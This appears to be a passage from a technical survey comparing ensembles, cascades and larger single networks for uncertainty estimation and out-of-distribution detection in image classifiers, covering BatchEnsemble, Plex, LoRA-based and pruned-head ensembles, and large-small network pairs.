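In one of Xia and Bouganis's tests, half of the images were unknown. Only 5% of known images lie beyond the threshold on the uncertain side, so the window held 15% of them instead of 20%. Yet about 50% of the mixture went to the second network. If $u$ is the share of unknown images inside the window, then

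$$0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5\,u = 0.50$$

so $u$ is about 0.85. The average cost was then about 1.5 times that of one network, compared with 1.15 if all images had been known. If only one image in ten were unknown, the same window would give a cost of about 1.22, so the slowdown matters mainly when unknown images are frequent.

The remedy is to set the window from the confidences of the incoming images, which needs no labels, so that it again contains the 10% on either side of the threshold. A system processing a stored collection can run the first network on every image, then select those nearest the threshold. A live system can update the window as images arrive. With adjusted windows, cascades matched or beat larger single networks in every OOD test.

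### Where the ensemble studies disagree

Abe and colleagues ask whether some single network can do what an ensemble does, while Xia and Bouganis ask which option does better for a given number of MACs. Both papers could be right if, for example, a single network needed 10 billion MACs to match a pair that uses 8 billion. Abe and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" for shifted images of known classes, while Xia and Bouganis use it for images of unknown classes.

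Some of the conflict is real, however. Abe and colleagues conclude that they know of no reason, apart from practical matters such as budget, to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network. The EfficientNet results suggest one, because adding a second network lowered the false positive rate in cases where increasing the size of a single network did not. But the evidence comes from two families with two training runs per size, and EfficientNet may be an unfavourable case for scaling, since Galil and colleagues' survey found that OOD detection improved with size much less consistently among EfficientNets than among ViTs. Settling the question would require matching a pair and a single network on accuracy, then comparing them on unknown classes.

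Lobacheva and colleagues found that splitting the budget across several networks helped even when the budget was small, whereas Xia and Bouganis found a slight loss at small budgets. The studies differ in data, architecture and measure, so there are several possible explanations. The most plausible is that small networks gain less from becoming larger on CIFAR than on ImageNet, where an EfficientNet-B0 still gains a lot.

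### Sharing weights: BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble reduces the memory that an ensemble needs. As Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, describe it, each layer has one weight matrix $W$ that all members share, and member $i$ adds two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \odot \big(r_i s_i^\top\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the member's weight from input $a$ to output $b$ is the shared weight times the $a$-th entry of $r_i$ and the $b$-th entry of $s_i$. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the shared matrix has 2.36 million weights, and each member adds 3,840, or 0.16% of that number.

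The computation does not shrink in the same way. The output of member $i$ for an input $x$ is

$$y_i = s_i \odot \big(W^\top (r_i \odot x)\big)$$

so the shared matrix has to multiply a different vector for every member. Thuy and Benoit call the entry-by-entry products the only additional computation, but the method also repeats each batch of images once per member, which multiplies the MACs. What it saves is mainly memory, and time on hardware that can process the copies in parallel. On synthetic pictures of 17 industrial parts, they found that BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty, with considerably less training time, test time and memory.

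*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found the opposite with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The members hardly disagreed in any test, and calibration was barely better than a single network's. On shifted images, a deep ensemble reduced ECE from 0.323 to 0.206. Even Monte Carlo dropout gave more ensemble-like gains than BatchEnsemble. The short vectors evidently do not guarantee that members learn different things, so anyone using BatchEnsemble for uncertainty estimates should first check whether its members disagree.

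### Size and method in Plex

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, tested BatchEnsemble in much larger networks. Their image models, called Plex, are vision transformers of 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. They pretrained them on ImageNet-21K or on JFT, a private Google collection of up to 4 billion images. They used BatchEnsemble only in some of the later layers, which keeps the extra computation small. They also added a last layer that models label noise separately for each image.

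Larger size and Plex's additions both improved calibration. Average ECE on three ordinary test sets was below 0.025, and Plex had roughly half the ECE of the same transformers without the additions. On six shifted sets, the additions lowered ECE by about 0.03. ECE also fell from the small to the base to the large model, although Minderer and colleagues had found slightly higher ECE in larger ViTs after temperature scaling. The Plex figures do not include temperature scaling.

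Size had a less consistent effect on ranking. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions rose with size from 0.867 to 0.874 to 0.877 on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the large version scored 0.892 and the two smaller ones both scored 0.936.

For detecting unknown classes, size mattered more than method. These are AUROCs for MSP, with CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as the known classes. The last three rows are large transformers without Plex's additions:

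| | CIFAR-100, unknown: CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, unknown: Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Plex, small | 0.864 | 0.773 |
| Plex, base | 0.906 | 0.801 |
| Plex, large | 0.954 | 0.831 |
| Single network | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| Deep ensemble, one shared pretraining run | 0.940 | 0.831 |
| Deep ensemble, separate pretraining runs | 0.946 | 0.834 |

Going from a small to a large network raised the AUROC by 0.090 and 0.058, while the additions raised the large network's AUROC by only 0.025 and 0.003. For their language models, by contrast, Tran and colleagues say that the choice of method affects uncertainty more than size does. A base-sized Plex language model was on average better calibrated than a large one without the additions.

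The paper also compares deep ensembles with larger single transformers. Each step up in size takes about four times as much computation, so an ensemble of four small networks uses about as much as one base network, and four base networks about as much as one large one. The larger single network tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and a higher overall reliability score. That score averages 139 measures, including accuracy and learning from few examples, so it does not measure confidence alone.

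This result seems to contradict Xia and Bouganis's finding that ensembles do better at high compute, since even a base transformer has far more parameters than most of their networks. The two results are consistent if the better choice depends on how quickly a model family is still improving with size. Splitting the compute helped a great deal for the VGGs on CIFAR-100, which had almost stopped improving, while scaling worked better for transformers pretrained on an enormous dataset, which were still improving quickly. If so, no fixed number of MACs marks the point where an ensemble becomes the better choice. A developer can estimate which option is better by training two sizes from the family and comparing the gain from the larger one with the gain from adding a second network of the smaller size.

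### Ensembles from one pretrained network

Few users pretrain their own networks. They download one and fine-tune it, which changes the economics of ensembling. Let $P$ be the cost of pretraining, $F$ the cost of fine-tuning and $M$ the number of members:

$$\text{separate pretraining: } M(P+F) \qquad\qquad \text{shared pretraining: } P + MF$$

If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and fine-tuning takes 1, training four separately pretrained members takes 404 units, while training four members from one pretrained network takes 104. Someone who downloads the pretrained network needs only 4. Sharing the network saves compute only during training, because each new image still has to pass through all four members.

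Fine-tuning an ensemble's members from the same starting point makes them less diverse. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) explain in *Asymmetric Duos* that such networks usually settle in the same loss basin, a region of similar weights that all fit the data well. One sign of this is that averaging their weights can produce a single working network, known as a model soup. Networks with such similar weights make similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions helps much less than it does for networks trained from scratch.

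In the Plex table, ensembles gained less over a single network when their members shared a pretraining run. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, ensembling raised AUROC by 0.011 with shared pretraining and by 0.017 with separate pretraining. On ImageNet the gains were 0.003 and 0.006. Sharing kept between half and two thirds of a small benefit, with a fraction of the training compute.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library with its own benchmark, reports results for an ensemble of three ViT-B/16 networks, each trained independently from scratch, first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 80.67% for one network to 82.19% for the ensemble. After temperature scaling, the ensemble could classify 67.9% of images with a 5% error rate if it abstained on the rest. Three full pretraining runs are a lot of computation for 1.5 percentage points of accuracy,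 and a larger transformer might have gained more with the same amount.

### Cheaper members from a shared backbone

In several recent methods, ensemble members share more than the starting point. The simplest method freezes the pretrained network except for its final classifier. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains several such classifiers on the same features and combines them, optionally with different augmentation or different subsets of the data. The network computes the features only once per image, so extra members add almost no compute. But if the features of two classes overlap, as those of dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' ResNet-18, every classifier receives the same overlapping features. Zhou and colleagues report that ensembles of this type have weaker and less consistent benefits than deep ensembles, and that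 single networks sometimes beat them at selective classification.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ inside the network as well. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, built from two thin matrices. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compared LoRA members with fully fine-tuned ones in agricultural image segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. With the same augmentation for all members, the LoRA members disagreed less. When augmentation differed between members, disagreement rose for both methods, and by one measure the LoRA members disagreed more than the fully fine-tuned ones. Members with few trainable weights can therefore still be diverse if their training differs. The experiment did not test whether this also holds for classification.

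*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) describes an ensemble whose members share the same directions in each weight matrix but learn separately how strongly to use them. The tests used transformers pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on small image collections. Ordinary deep ensembles improved accuracy on every collection and were well calibrated on most, but not on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, where the singular value ensemble was more accurate and much better calibrated. Part of its advantage came from the restricted fine-tuning rather than from averaging, because fine-tuning a single network this way improved accuracy and calibration on every collection. The short training runs on Oxford Pets may also have favoured a method with few weights to adjust.

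*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) presents Hydra Ensembles, a method that reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble's members. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which work independently. The method makes several copies of one pretrained transformer and removes different heads from each. It then merges the copies into one network, keeping each copy's remaining heads separate but averaging the copies' feed-forward weights. All members run in a single pass, at close to the speed of one network.

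Gabetni and colleagues report uncertainty estimates that match or surpass those of deep ensembles. They also warn that common pruning methods can preserve accuracy while harming calibration. They prove that pruning raises the loss more on noisy images than on clean ones, but only under certain assumptions. One is that pruning moves the weights in a direction that does not lower the loss on noisy images. They recommend fine-tuning the copies after ordinary pruning, or choosing the heads using noisy validation images.

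### A large network with a small partner

Zhou and colleagues avoid shared pretraining by pairing a large network with a much smaller one of a different architecture. In one pair, the large network is a ConvNeXt-Base, which has 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet and uses about 15 billion operations per image. The other is a small convolutional network with 79.7% accuracy that uses 1.6 billion. Adding the small network increases computation by about 11%, whereas adding a second ConvNeXt-Base would double it.

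Equal averaging would give the weaker network too much influence, so the method combines the logits with two fitted weights:

$$z = w_{\text{large}}\, z^{\text{large}} + w_{\text{small}}\, z^{\text{small}}$$

The weights minimize NLL on held-out images. Fitting them takes seconds, as with temperature scaling, and if the small network is useless, its weight can go to zero. Suppose the large network's logits for "wolf" and "husky" are 2.0 and 1.9, and the small network's are 1.0 and 2.0. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the combined logits are 2.2 and 2.3, so the small network changes a close prediction from "wolf" to "husky". If the large network's logits were 5.0 and 1.9, the small network would have little effect.

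Zhou and colleagues paired four large networks with smaller ones and tested them on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, a collection of 256 object categories, and wildlife camera images from familiar and new locations. Accuracy improved consistently once the smaller network added about 10% to the computation. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions rose in almost all cases, often even when the smaller network added less than that. It also rose when the researchers kept the large network's predicted class and used the pair only to estimate confidence, so better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. ECE changed little because temperature scaling had already calibrated the large networks.

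A pair that uses 10% to 20% more computation than one network needs much less than an ordinary ensemble, and a user can assemble it from downloaded networks. The main comparison, however, is with the large network alone. A single network with 10% to 20% more computation might gain as much, although downloadable families rarely include sizes so close together.
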